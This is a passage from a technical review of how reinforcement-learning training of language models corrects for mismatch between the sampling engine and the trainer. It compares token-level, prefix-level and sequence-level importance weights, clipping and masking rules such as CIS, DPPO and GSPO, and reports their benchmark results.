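and the update would widen the gap. That happens when the advantage is positive and p is already above q, or when the advantage is negative and p is already below q. Because p is the trainer's current probability, the mask covers policy lag and engine mismatch together.

The difference |p − q| approximates the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary. Qi and colleagues prove that the first-order approximation behind token weights differs from the true change in expected reward by at most 2ξT(T − 1)D², where ξ is the largest absolute reward, T is the maximum response length and D is the largest total variation distance at any prefix. PPO limits |p/q − 1| for the sampled token. Its average over the sampler's draws is twice the total variation distance at that prefix, but a single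 draw gives a very noisy estimate.

Their examples show that the ratio can be a misleading measure of how much a token's probability changes. Raising the probability from 0.001% to 0.1% gives a ratio of 100, although the change is less than 0.1 percentage points. Lowering it from 99% to 80% is a change of 19 points, yet the ratio is 0.81, which is within PPO's clip range of 0.8 to 1.2. The bound supports the choice of distance but gives little guidance on the threshold. With responses of 1,000 tokens and rewards of 0 or 1, D would have to be below about 0.0007 for the bound to keep the error under one, and practical thresholds are far higher.

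### Which tokens cause the collapse?

Qi and colleagues tested the rules by training a 1.5-billion-parameter dense model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% training accuracy. DPPO came close. Training with token weights but no mask collapsed, and capping the weights made it collapse sooner. They suspect that the cap mostly suppresses rare tokens, which have the noisiest ratios. Yao and colleagues found instead that token weighting needed the cap to stay stable. The two teams used different models and settings, so neither result rules out the other.

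In another experiment, Qi and colleagues isolated the harmful tokens. They started from uncapped weights and masked only those tokens in wrong answers whose probability was at least 0.5 lower in the trainer than in the sampler. At most 0.5% of the updates met this condition, but masking them stabilised training. Training still collapsed when they raised the threshold to 0.8, and when they measured the drop from p_old instead of q.

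Every token this mask removes has a ratio of 0.5 or less, because a probability that falls by 0.5 must at least halve. So the collapse in this experiment came from tokens with small weights, which TIS leaves unchanged. Qi and colleagues suggest that strongly penalising a token to which the model gave a high probability can damage what the model has learned.

In larger runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and remained stable where several baselines collapsed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, it also beat baselines that forced the trainer to use the sampler's expert choices, even though DPPO did not use this technique. Tests with chat models and a learned reward gave similar results. An approximation that tracks the 20 most likely tokens did no better than |p − q|, which needs only probabilities the system already has.

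Other work adjusts the mask or its threshold. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) keeps DPPO's boundary but gradually reduces a token's weight to zero as the token approaches it. Beyond the boundary, the weight turns negative, which pushes the token's probability back. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) scales the threshold with the prediction's entropy, so the mask is more sensitive where the model is confident.

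### The ratio as a shift in log-odds

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, start from how the two programs' errors arise. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total to obtain probabilities. The odds of a token, p/(1 − p), are therefore its exponentiated logit divided by the sum of all the others. If the sampler's logit for one token is too low by 0.5 and all other logits agree, the two programs' log-odds for that token differ by exactly 0.5, whether the token is rare or almost certain.

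Yu and colleagues call the difference in log-odds ε. At identical weights, p_old equals p, so k = p/q and

ε = log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)].

Exponentiating both sides and multiplying by 1 − p gives

(1 − p) exp(ε) = p(1 − q)/q = p/q − p = k − p,

and therefore

k = p + (1 − p) exp(ε).

Subtracting one from both sides gives k − 1 = (1 − p)(exp(ε) − 1), so the ratio's distance from one depends on the mismatch ε and on the probability 1 − p that the trainer gives to other tokens.

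Suppose exp(ε) = 3, so the token's odds are three times as high in the trainer as in the sampler. If the trainer's probability p is 0.1, the ratio is 0.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8. If p is 0.99, it is 0.99 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02. A fixed cap of 2 therefore truncates the unlikely token's weight but not the likely token's, although the logit difference is the same in both cases. For the cap to affect the likely token, exp(ε) would have to exceed 101.

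This matters only if ε is similar for rare and likely tokens. Yu and colleagues checked this on 12.3 million tokens from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a small mixture-of-experts model. They grouped the tokens by 1 − p, which ranged from about 0.0000015 to 0.68. Across the groups, the typical size of ε varied by a factor of 1.8, while the typical size of log k varied by a factor of about 320,000. A single threshold on ε therefore comes much closer to treating equal mismatches equally than a single threshold on log k does.

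### The heavy tail in mixture-of-experts models

In the same measurements, the mismatch was much more extreme in a mixture-of-experts model than in a dense model of the same family. In the dense model, the log-odds differed by more than 1 for 0.028% of tokens, and never by more than 2.13. In the mixture-of-experts model, they differed by more than 1 for 1.13% of tokens, and the largest difference was 19.38.

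Routing explains part of this tail. At a typical position, the two programs chose different experts in three or four of the model's 24 layers. Where they agreed in every layer, 4.5% of the logits differed by more than 0.5, compared with 18.5% where they disagreed in seven or more layers. Even 4.5% is far above the dense model's 0.003%. Different routing earlier in the text may account for the rest, because its effects carry over to later tokens. Yu and colleagues could not test this because only 0.25% of tokens had matching routes throughout their prefix.

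Training made the tail more extreme. After 86 training steps, Yu and colleagues scored about 511,000 tokens with both programs at the same weights. The average of exp(ε) was 7.07, but the average of its square was 9.2 million. The second figure overstates the effect on training, because exp(ε) is multiplied by 1 − p in the ratio. With that factor included, the average square was 22.9. Their upper bound on the error of the exact correction is therefore more than twenty times the variance bound for an uncorrected update.

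These averages depend on very few tokens. One token with a ratio of about 3,400 among the 511,000 would be enough to produce the 22.9, so another sample could give a very different value.

### Calibrated importance sampling

Calibrated importance sampling (CIS) limits the mismatch before it becomes a ratio. Yu and colleagues cap exp(ε) at 1 + λ, where λ is a constant, and put the capped value back into the identity. Since p + (1 − p)(1 + λ) = 1 + λ(1 − p), the weight becomes

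min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p)).

With the paper's setting of λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.07 for a token with p = 0.1 and 1.023 for one with p = 0.99. This cap is looser than a fixed cap of 2 when p is below about 0.57, and tighter above that.

The table compares the rules on two tokens, the fourth token of the five-token example and the token that IcePop and KPop treated differently. Both gaps are assumed to come from engine mismatch, and the DPPO threshold is illustrative.

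| Rule | Weight when q = 1%, p = 6% | Weight when q = 99.9%, p = 55% |
|---|---|---|
| TIS, cap of 2 | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| KPop, threshold of 2 | 6.0 | 0 |
| DPPO, δ = 0.2 | 6.0 | 0 in wrong answers, 0.55 in correct ones |
| CIS, λ = 2.3 | 3.16 | 0.55 |

CIS needs a floor on the 1 − p term in its cap. As p approaches one, the cap does too, and eventually its distance from one is smaller than the precision of the stored log-probabilities. The trainer then truncates weights because of rounding errors. Yu and colleagues therefore replace 1 − p with 0.005 whenever it is smaller. Without this floor, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 34.78% to 29.02%, which was worse than training with no correction.

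A likely reason is that the cap limits the ratios only from above. Rounding errors push some ratios slightly above one and others slightly below, and these errors balance on average. A cap very close to one removes the upward errors but keeps the downward ones, so the weights become systematically too small. Setting λ to zero does this to every token, and accuracy dropped to 8.75%.

Raising small weights was even more harmful. Yu and colleagues tried a lower limit of one half on exp(ε), which gives every token a weight of at least (1 + p)/2. Accuracy fell to 6.01%, below the model's 28.93% before training. For example, if a token has a probability of 50% in the sampler and 0.1% in the trainer, its proper weight is 0.002. The lower limit raises that weight to about 0.5, so the token counts as if the trainer gave it a probability of 25%. Raising small weights could also remove little noise,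 because ratios below one accounted for only 0.04% of the variance.

### The comparison on three models

Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks, including the GSM8K test set. The table gives each method's average accuracy over three runs, in percent.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
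| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| TIS | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| KPop | 33.50 | 36.22 | 69.06 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

CIS has the highest average on all three models, but its lead over the next-best rule in the table is 0.4 to 0.8 points, and averages for the same method typically varied by about half a point between runs. Its advantage over training without a correction is much clearer than its advantage over IcePop. On knowledge and programming questions not used in training, CIS scored 56.79% and IcePop 56.60%, which is not a meaningful difference.

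Tuning may explain part of CIS's lead. Yu and colleagues chose λ on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and gave the competing methods their default settings. With the other positive values of λ they tried on this model, CIS averaged between 32.53% and 34.08%, always slightly below IcePop. But they kept the same λ for the other two models, and CIS led there too.

A test of which tokens to truncate gives stronger support for the central idea. Yu and colleagues lowered the fixed cap of TIS to 1.13 so that it truncated about 4% of tokens, roughly the same share as CIS. TIS then reached 8.88% accuracy, compared with 34.78% for CIS. CIS truncates mainly likely tokens and removes little weight from them, while the fixed cap removes much more weight from unlikely tokens. Their theory does not establish this advantage, because any finite cap gives a similar error bound.

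KPop's result also depends on its implementation. When both programs rounded a token's probability to exactly one, the original code computed an undefined divergence and masked the token. It intervened on 22% of tokens, which fell to 0.45% after Yu and colleagues fixed the calculation. The table shows the fixed version. As expected from a rule that doesn't cap the weight, its gradient norm still peaked at 29 on Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, compared with less than 4 for TIS, IcePop and CIS.

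In these runs, IcePop mostly masked tokens with ratios below 0.5, which CIS leaves unchanged, so its good result cannot come only from removing large ratios. Qi and colleagues traced the collapse in their runs to ratios in that same range, although they measured the full ratio p/q. Together, the findings suggest combining an upper cap like CIS's with a mask for likely tokens whose probability has fallen sharply. Yu and colleagues did not test such a combination or include DPPO in their comparison.

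Their experiments were also short, with runs of 87 steps and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. The uncorrected runs did not collapse, so the comparison measures accuracy under moderate mismatch but cannot show which rule would prevent a collapse like the one the Ling team saw after 180 steps. All the training problems were grade-school mathematics, and none of the trained models was dense.

Marek and Ryabinin object that all these rules bring back some of the bias that importance sampling removes, and propose subtracting that bias directly. The rules also do not correct the frequency of each prefix, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

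## The case for weighting the whole response

Because the grader scores a complete response, the exact importance weight is the sequence ratio

w = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T,

where r_t is the token ratio at position t and T is the number of tokens. Every token in the response gets this same weight, and the policy gradient is

E_q[w · A · Σ ∇log p].

In the response with token ratios of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1, 6.0 and 1.0, all five scores are weighted by the product of the ratios, 5.94. Li and Liu show that this estimator is unbiased, however large the mismatch. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) includes a baseline in the advantage A. The baseline adds no bias, because the weighted score of the whole response averages zero.

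No other weight in use has this guarantee when the reward comes at the end of the response. But the exact weight's variance grows so fast with length that nobody uses it to train on long responses.

### What token weights leave out

Each factor in w corrects the choice of one token. Multiplying by r_t gives the same average as if the trainer had drawn token t and the sampler had drawn the others. The table shows which distribution each part of the response effectively comes from in the update for token t.

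| Weight on token t | Earlier tokens | Token t | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | q | q | q |
| Token ratio | q | p | q |
| Prefix ratio (all ratios up to t) | p | p | q |
| Sequence ratio | p | p | p |

The later tokens matter because the reward depends on them too. Suppose the trainer would usually finish a calculation correctly, but a low-precision sampler often makes mistakes in the last lines. A good early step then earns less reward in the data than it would under the trainer, and weighting that step alone cannot correct this.

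Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for what the token-level objective drops. For two tokens,

r_1 r_2 − 1 = (r_1 − 1) r_2 + (r_2 − 1),

and repeating this step for a longer response gives

w − 1 = Σ (r_t − 1) × (product of all later ratios).

The token-level objective replaces the product of later ratios with one. The expected reward therefore differs from its token-level approximation by

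E_q[R Σ (r_t − 1)(product of all later ratios − 1)].

A term in this sum is large only if the programs disagree at token t and again later in the same response. In the five-token example, only one token has a large mismatch, so the token-level sum (5.0) is a good approximation of w − 1 (4.94). If the last token also had a ratio of 6.0, w − 1 would be 34.64, but the token-level sum would be only 10.0.

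### A bias that grows with the square of length

Li and Liu judge an estimator by how much one training step can be expected to improve the reward. Let g be the true gradient, ĝ its estimate from a batch, η the learning rate and L a limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A standard inequality then gives

expected improvement ≥ η g · E[ĝ] − (L η²/2) E[‖ĝ‖²].

Bias affects the first term. If the average estimate points far enough away from g, the term becomes negative and the step can reduce the reward, no matter how large the batch is. Variance affects the second term. A noisy estimate forces a lower learning rate, which slows or stalls training.

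Li and Liu use the total variation distance to measure the source of bias and the χ² divergence to measure the source of variance, and they warn against using one in place of the other. For example, if p gives a token a probability of 1% and q gives it 0.01%, the effective sample size is halved, although the total variation distance is only about one percentage point.

For token weights, their bound on the bias is of order T²D, where D is the largest total variation distance between the two next-token distributions at any prefix. The square comes from summing errors over positions. At position t, the t − 1 earlier tokens can shift the distribution of prefixes by up to (t − 1)D, and the T − t later tokens can shift the distribution of continuations by up to (T − t)D. These shifts add up to at most (T − 1)D for each of the response's T scores.

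This bound is proportional to D, while the error in the objective is proportional to D², because each dropped term in the objective requires two mismatches. The gradient has a first-order error because a token's weight leaves out the deviations of all the other tokens.

The bounds are much better for showing how error grows with response length than for estimating how much harm the mismatch actually does. Li and colleagues calculate that the classical bound on the error in the objective is 1,677 for responses of 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. If the mismatch is also rare across the response, their tighter proofs reduce the bound to 4.1, which is still about four times the largest possible reward.

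Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, derive a bound that also grows as T² for an uncorrected gradient, so the growth rate does not separate token weights from no weights either. The argument against token weights therefore shows that they leave a bias that can grow quickly with length, but not that they make the update worse than no correction would.

### A variance that grows exponentially

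At a given prefix, the χ² divergence is

χ² = Σ (p − q)²/q = E_q[r²] − 1,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. The average squared token ratio is therefore 1 + χ², and the effective sample size for that one choice is 1/(1 + χ²).

To extend this to a response, hold everything but the last token fixed and average w² over that token. The result is the squared product of the earlier ratios, multiplied by 1 + χ². Doing the same for the token before it, and so on back to the first, gives

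E_q[w²] = (1 + χ²)^T

if χ² is the same at every prefix. When it varies, Li and Liu use its largest value and get an upper bound.

With χ² = 0.001 per token, weighting a single token keeps 99.9% of the effective sample size. For a response of 4,096 tokens, the average squared weight is 1.001 to the power of 4,096, or about 60, so a batch of 1,024 such responses has an effective sample size of about 17. At 32,768 tokens, the maximum length in the Qwen team's experiments, the average squared weight is about 1.7 × 10¹⁴, and no feasible batch gives a usable estimate.

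A χ² of 0.001 is realistic. For small differences, χ² is about twice the KL divergence, so the KL of 0.00064 per token that Ma and colleagues measured on the dense model Qwen3-8B corresponds to a χ² of roughly 0.0013. Rare tokens with very large ratios would make it higher.

A developer can check these quantities before choosing a correction. The *training inference mismatch* page in the documentation for Swift, a training library, describes an option that logs χ² and other diagnostics without changing the update. But the effective sample size measured on 1,024 responses, as a fraction of the batch, cannot fall below 1/1,024, even when the true value is far lower. A very low reading is a reason to distrust the sequence weights, but a moderate reading on long responses is only weak evidence that they are reliable.

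### Truncating or masking the sequence ratio

Developers who weight whole responses therefore limit the sequence ratio w with a cap C. A *truncated sequence weight* is min(w, C). A *masked sequence weight* is w when w ≤ C and zero otherwise. For the five-token response and a cap of 2, truncation gives every token a weight of 2, and masking gives every token a weight of 0. Truncating each token's own ratio at the same cap changes only the fourth token's weight.

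Truncating and masking the sequence weight both reintroduce bias. The weighted score of the response also no longer averages zero, which is the property that kept the baseline from adding bias. Truncating token weights shifts this average much less, because at most prefixes very little probability falls on tokens whose weights exceed the cap. A limited sequence weight therefore partly corrects prefixes and continuations, but it can lose some of the protection that token weights provide at each token choice.

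The bias added by the cap depends on the response's length. Suppose the mismatch at each token is small and independent of the others, with χ² = 0.001. For a response of T tokens, the logarithm of w is a sum of many small terms, so it roughly follows a normal distribution with mean −0.0005T and variance 0.001T. The mean is negative because the sampler more often draws tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does. A cap of 2 gives the following values.

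| Tokens in the response | Median of w | Responses above the cap | Average truncated weight | Average masked weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.61 | 12% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 4,096 | 0.13 | 9% | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 32,768 | 0.00000008 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The exact weight averages one at every response length. For long responses, a few enormous weights produce that average, while almost all the others are close to zero. The cap limits the enormous weights and leaves the rest unchanged, so long responses contribute almost nothing to the update.

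A common objection is that a mask on the product rejects long responses more often. In this model, a mask with only an upper limit rejects more responses as length increases until the share peaks at about 12%, near 1,400 tokens. The share then declines because the weights of longer responses are mostly far below the cap. If the mask also has a lower limit, the share rejected keeps rising with length. A range from 0.5 to 2 keeps 46% of responses at 1,000 tokens, 16% at 4,096 and 0.2% at 32,768.

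The objection is essentially right in both cases, since long responses lose their influence whether a mask rejects them or their weights are tiny. If hard problems need long solutions, training relies mostly on the problems with short ones. Raising the cap isn't practical. For the average masked weight to reach one half at 32,768 tokens, the cap would have to be about 13 million, which would let through the weights it is meant to stop.

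These figures assume that errors are independent and that χ² is the same for every token, neither of which is true in real systems. They still show why methods that operate on whole responses usually adjust for length, for example by using the geometric mean of the token ratios. The geometric mean is a different weight, however, and has its own bias.

### Four failed runs with tools

The practical case for sequence weights began with a series of training runs that collapsed at ByteDance. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) were using GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems over several turns using tools. Each step used 64 prompts with 16 responses each, and the learning rate was one millionth. Some runs made one update per batch, and others split the batch into four. In all four runs, the reward rose before the gradient norm exploded and the model collapsed.

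The usual remedies did not help. Liu and colleagues suspected the gap between the inference engine and the training framework because even the runs with a single update per batch failed. Those runs have no policy lag from mini-batches to explain the failure.

They then compared token-level and whole-response corrections, and concluded that token weights were not enough to fully stabilise training. *Beyond Precision* summarises their argument as being that token weights correct at the wrong level. Lu (2025), in *LLM-RL Training Stability*, a review of this and related work, reports that masking whole responses worked better than truncating their weights. Masking stabilised training and took the model past its pre-collapse peak.

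Liu and colleagues have since revised their account, limiting its claims to the runs that support them and correcting several derivations and readings of the figures. The experiments are good evidence that a sequence mask can rescue this kind of run, but weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods.

Results on different hardware also suggested that engine mismatch was involved. Lu lists typical KL divergences between the sampler and the trainer of 0.0005 to 0.001 on Nvidia's H20 GPUs, 0.001 to 0.01 on the L20 and 0.01 to 1 on the A100. A run that collapsed on L20s could stabilize immediately when engineers resumed it from a checkpoint on H20s. The algorithm and the weights were the same, so the difference must come from the hardware and the numerical errors that depend on it.

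The same measurements show that the exact weight is least usable on the systems that most need a correction. At the upper end of the L20 range, χ² is about 0.02, and the average squared weight of a response of only 1,000 tokens is about 400 million.

Masked and truncated sequence weights may have helped because they reduce the influence of a whole response when one of its tokens is badly mismatched, a benefit that has little to do with unbiased estimation. Lu explains that text returned by a tool can be unlike anything in the model's training, so the model then produces more unlikely tokens, where the sampler and trainer disagree most. The trainer may give such a token a probability orders of magnitude lower than the sampler did. If the token ratio is 0.001, a token weight nearly removes that token but leaves the later tokens' weights unchanged. A sequence weight shrinks the whole response's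 contribution by the same factor, including the text that followed from the unlikely token.

This would make the sequence ratio useful for detecting damaged responses even where it is a poor estimator. Liu and colleagues report that Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, also used sequence-level masking when training its code-search model SWE-grep.

A later experiment supports token-level correction instead. *Beyond Precision*, which Li and Liu co-wrote, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems with the same learning rate. Without a correction, accuracy collapsed at around step 300. Corrections at both levels prolonged training, but only token truncation prevented a collapse. Most of the others eventually failed, and more completely than the uncorrected run.

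Response length may be part of the explanation. The average response in this setting grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 around step 100. With χ² = 0.001, growth from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens would raise the average squared sequence weight from 2.7 to about 55, even if the mismatch per token stayed the same. A fixed cap would also truncate much more than it did at the start. The experiment did not test this explanation. The two studies also differ in model size and task, so they do not show which difference made token truncation succeed in one and fall short in the other.

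### Weighting by the prefix

The prefix ratio is an intermediate option between the token ratio and the sequence ratio. It is the product of the token ratios up to and including position t. In the five-token example, the prefix ratios are 1.0, 0.9, 0.99, 5.94 and 5.94. The first three tokens keep weights near one because the large mismatch comes after them.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, argue that this is the right weight for each token. Their proof depends on the average of the later ratios. With the tokens up to position t fixed,

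E_q[product of all later ratios] = Σ q(rest) · p(rest)/q(rest) = Σ p(rest) = 1,

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. The score of token t depends only on the tokens up to t. If its advantage does too, the later ratios multiply a quantity that is already fixed, so they average out to one and only add noise. Dropping them leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

The weights of early tokens become much less noisy. With χ² = 0.001 and a response of 4,096 tokens, the average squared prefix ratio at token 410 is about 1.5, compared with 60 for the sequence ratio. The benefit shrinks for later tokens, and at the last token the two ratios are the same.

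Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to per-decision importance sampling, which Precup, Sutton and Singh introduced in 2000. In that setting, rewards can arrive throughout an episode, and a reward needs correction only for the actions that came before it. A language model usually receives a single reward after its last token, so that reward needs correction for every token in the response.

The proof holds if the advantage of token t is the expected gain from choosing that token under the trainer's policy, which a perfect critic could supply. GRPO has no critic and gives every token the advantage of the finished response. That advantage depends on the later tokens, so the later ratios no longer average out. As in the table of distributions above, the prefix ratio corrects the text up to token t, but the rest of the response still follows the sampler's distribution.

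The prefix ratio is therefore also biased when the reward is for the whole response. The expected reward of the sampler's continuation can differ from that of the trainer's by up to (T − t)D. The prefix ratio removes the part of the bias that comes from earlier tokens, but the worst-case bias summed over all positions still grows as T². Zhang and colleagues' training runs use the group-relative reward of the whole response, so the proof of exactness does not apply to them.

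Their method, CTPO, uses the prefix ratio inside a PPO-style clip. The logarithm of the prefix ratio is a sum of t terms, so its standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of t. Measurements at three points in training on Qwen3-4B confirmed this. With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, the clip affected almost none of the early tokens and up to 20% of the late ones. CTPO lets the limits widen with position, from

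exp(−0.025 √t) to exp(0.05 √t).

At the 100th token, this allows ratios from about 0.78 to 1.65, and at the 8,000th from about 0.11 to 87. With these bounds, the clip affected 5% to 10% of tokens at all positions. This answers the length objection for clipping rates, but late tokens can get much larger weights, which adds noise.

Zhang and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code, with up to five turns and 8,000 tokens per response. They compared CTPO with GRPO, which uses token ratios, and with GSPO, which uses the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on four mathematics competitions.

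| Weight | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Token ratio (GRPO) | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO) | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| Prefix ratio with fixed limits | not tested | 55.7 |
| Prefix ratio with widening limits (CTPO) | 51.4 | 58.8 |

CTPO did best on both models, but on the 14-billion-parameter model, more of its lead over GSPO came from the clip than from the prefix ratio. With fixed clipping limits, the prefix ratio scored only 0.2 points above GSPO, and widening the limits added the other 3.1. Most of those 3.1 points came from one competition, AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 55.5% to 65.0%. On the other three, widening the limits added between 0.4 and 1.6 points.

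The product did less well in a test with longer responses and older data. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, also derive the prefix ratio as the exact correction, again for an advantage that belongs to the trainer. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on responses of up to 20,480 tokens that were 64 to 79 updates old. With the prefix ratio limited to between 0 and 5, the best checkpoint averaged 52.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.6% for CISPO, which applies the same limits to the token ratio.

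This is the most direct comparison of the two weights under heavy policy lag, and the theoretically better one scored almost four points lower. Lei and colleagues attribute the result to extreme products concentrated near the end of a response, where so many weights reach the limit that they carry little information.

The proposed alternative, MinPRO, replaces the product of the earlier ratios with the smallest of them. It scored 58.3% in the same test, and 57.2% when the data was 256 to 271 updates old. On fresh data, MinPRO scored 59.3% and GSPO 59.2%, so MinPRO helps mainly when the data is many updates old.

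However, MinPRO approximates the prefix ratio poorly. In the five-token example, it gives the last token a weight of 0.9, while the prefix ratio is 5.94. The 0.9 is the smallest earlier ratio multiplied by the token's own ratio of 1.0. The smallest earlier ratio can only stay the same or fall over the response, so MinPRO reduces the influence of text that follows an unlikely token but never compensates for prefixes that the sampler reaches too rarely. Its success suggests that, with very old data, suppressing what follows a badly mismatched token helps more than correcting the frequency of every prefix.

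## Length-normalised ratios and discarding whole responses

The product of a response's token ratios is too noisy to use as a weight when the response is long, but their geometric mean stays close to one at any length. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) bases its training method, GSPO, on this *length-normalised ratio*. The Qwen team released GSPO in July 2025 and used it to train its latest Qwen3 models. Other developers use a similar average only for deciding which responses to discard.

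### The geometric mean and its clip

For a response of T tokens, GSPO computes

s = (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T)^(1/T) = exp((1/T) Σ log r_t).

In the published version, the token ratio is p/p_old, so s reflects only policy lag. GSPO applies the PPO rule once per response, with s in place of the token ratio. If s exceeds the upper limit for a correct answer, or falls below the lower limit for a wrong one, the whole response contributes no gradient. The limits are 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO's token ratios in the same experiments.

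Zheng and colleagues take the root because a few tokens can change the product dramatically and because responses of different lengths would otherwise need different limits. The root also changes the gradient. Differentiating s · A gives every token in the response the same weight, s · A/T, so a token in a long answer gets less weight than a token in a short one. GRPO also divides by length, which lowered scores in the Qwen team's later experiments.

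Their case against token ratios is less convincing. They argue that importance sampling needs many draws, whereas each token ratio comes from a single draw at its prefix. But the sampler also draws each whole response only once. Both methods average over the batch, and the token-weighted score has mean zero at every prefix even without repeated draws there. Unequal token weights do add noise, which a shared weight avoids. Five months later, Zheng and colleagues defended token ratios as a first-order approximation and kept PPO's token-level clip, which they said worked decently.

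The experiments used a mixture-of-experts model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four mini-batches per batch. For the same amount of computation, GSPO reached a higher training reward than GRPO and scored better on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks. GSPO also trained stably without *Routing Replay*, which GRPO needed. This technique records the experts that processed each token and reuses them during the update. Without it, about 10% of the experts active for a given response changed after a single update, and GRPO's token ratios fluctuated too much for training to converge.

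GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet the model trained with GSPO learned faster. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy.

### Why the geometric mean is not an importance weight

Only the full product of the token ratios is an exact importance weight for a response. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the geometric mean is 1.01 whatever the response's length, but the trainer is about 21,000 times as likely as the sampler to write a 1,000-token response and only 1.105 times as likely to write a ten-token one. In the five-token example, the exact weight is 5.94 and the geometric mean is 1.43.

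For responses of a fixed length, the weighted average is

Σ q(y) · (p(y)/q(y))^(1/T) · f(y) = Σ q(y)^(1 − 1/T) · p(y)^(1/T) · f(y).

Up to a constant factor, length-normalised weights make responses count as if they came from a blend of the sampler's and trainer's distributions, in which the trainer contributes 1/T of the log-probability for a response of T tokens. At 1,000 tokens, that share is 0.1%, so the weight corrects almost none of the mismatch. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object in *VESPO* that the strength of the correction depends on response length, and *ReSPO* (2026) makes the same objection.

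*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) offers another interpretation of the ratio s, based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The ratio s equals the response's perplexity under the old weights divided by its perplexity under the new ones. It therefore measures how much more predictable a typical token has become, which is a sensible way to compare responses of different lengths.

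*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) defends the geometric mean on the grounds that, when updates are small, it lowers variance and adds only bounded bias. Its method takes the mean over segments of a response. If every token in a 20-token segment has a ratio of 1.01, the geometric mean is 1.01 and the exact ratio is 1.22, so the bias is moderate. For a whole response of 1,000 such tokens, the bias is far larger, because the mean is still 1.01 but the exact ratio is about 21,000.

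### The clip does most of the work

If s usually stays close to one, weighting by it changes little, so GSPO's effect must come mainly from the responses it drops. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B by removing the weight and keeping the clip. The reward curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped.

The same clip allows a larger change in total probability for a longer response. An upper limit of 1.0004 on the geometric mean of the token ratios caps their product at about 1.5 for 1,000 tokens, 55 for 10,000 and 490,000 for 32,768.

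Shen and colleagues avoid the root. Their method, VESPO, multiplies a response's gradient by

w^a · exp(b(1 − w)),

where w is the full sequence ratio, and a and b are 2 and 3 for correct answers and 3 and 2 for wrong ones. The weight is one at w = 1 and falls smoothly towards zero when w is very small or very large. They compared the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base while increasing the number of mini-batches per batch, and therefore the lag. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

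| Mini-batches per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0 | 59.9 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| 16 | 51.1 | 58.3 | 67.3 |
| 32 | 52.4 | 50.0 | 64.5 |
| 64 | 48.6 | 47.6 | 61.8 |

GSPO scored higher than GRPO with up to 16 mini-batches, but not with more. The comparison uses each run's best checkpoint, so it does not reflect that the GSPO run with four mini-batches collapsed at around step 1,200.

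When Shen and colleagues replaced w with the geometric mean in VESPO's formula, training collapsed at about step 350. They attribute this to long responses dominating the gradient. But taking the root also brings nearly every weight close to one (a geometric mean of 1.01 gives a weight of 0.99), and VESPO has no clip. The altered method therefore neither corrects the data nor filters it, which may be enough to explain the collapse.

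*ESPO* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found less benefit from GSPO. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GSPO averaged 33.4% on four benchmarks after 200 training steps, about the same as DAPO's 33.2% and well below the 41.1% of CISPO, which caps token weights and drops nothing. The paper argues that clipping whole responses wastes many usable samples. Shen and colleagues found the opposite order with eight mini-batches. CISPO collapsed at around step 280, and its best checkpoint averaged 48.7%, compared with GSPO's 59.1%. GSPO's clipping may slow early learning but help prevent collapse in longer runs, though the two studies also used different data and settings, which could explain the conflicting results.

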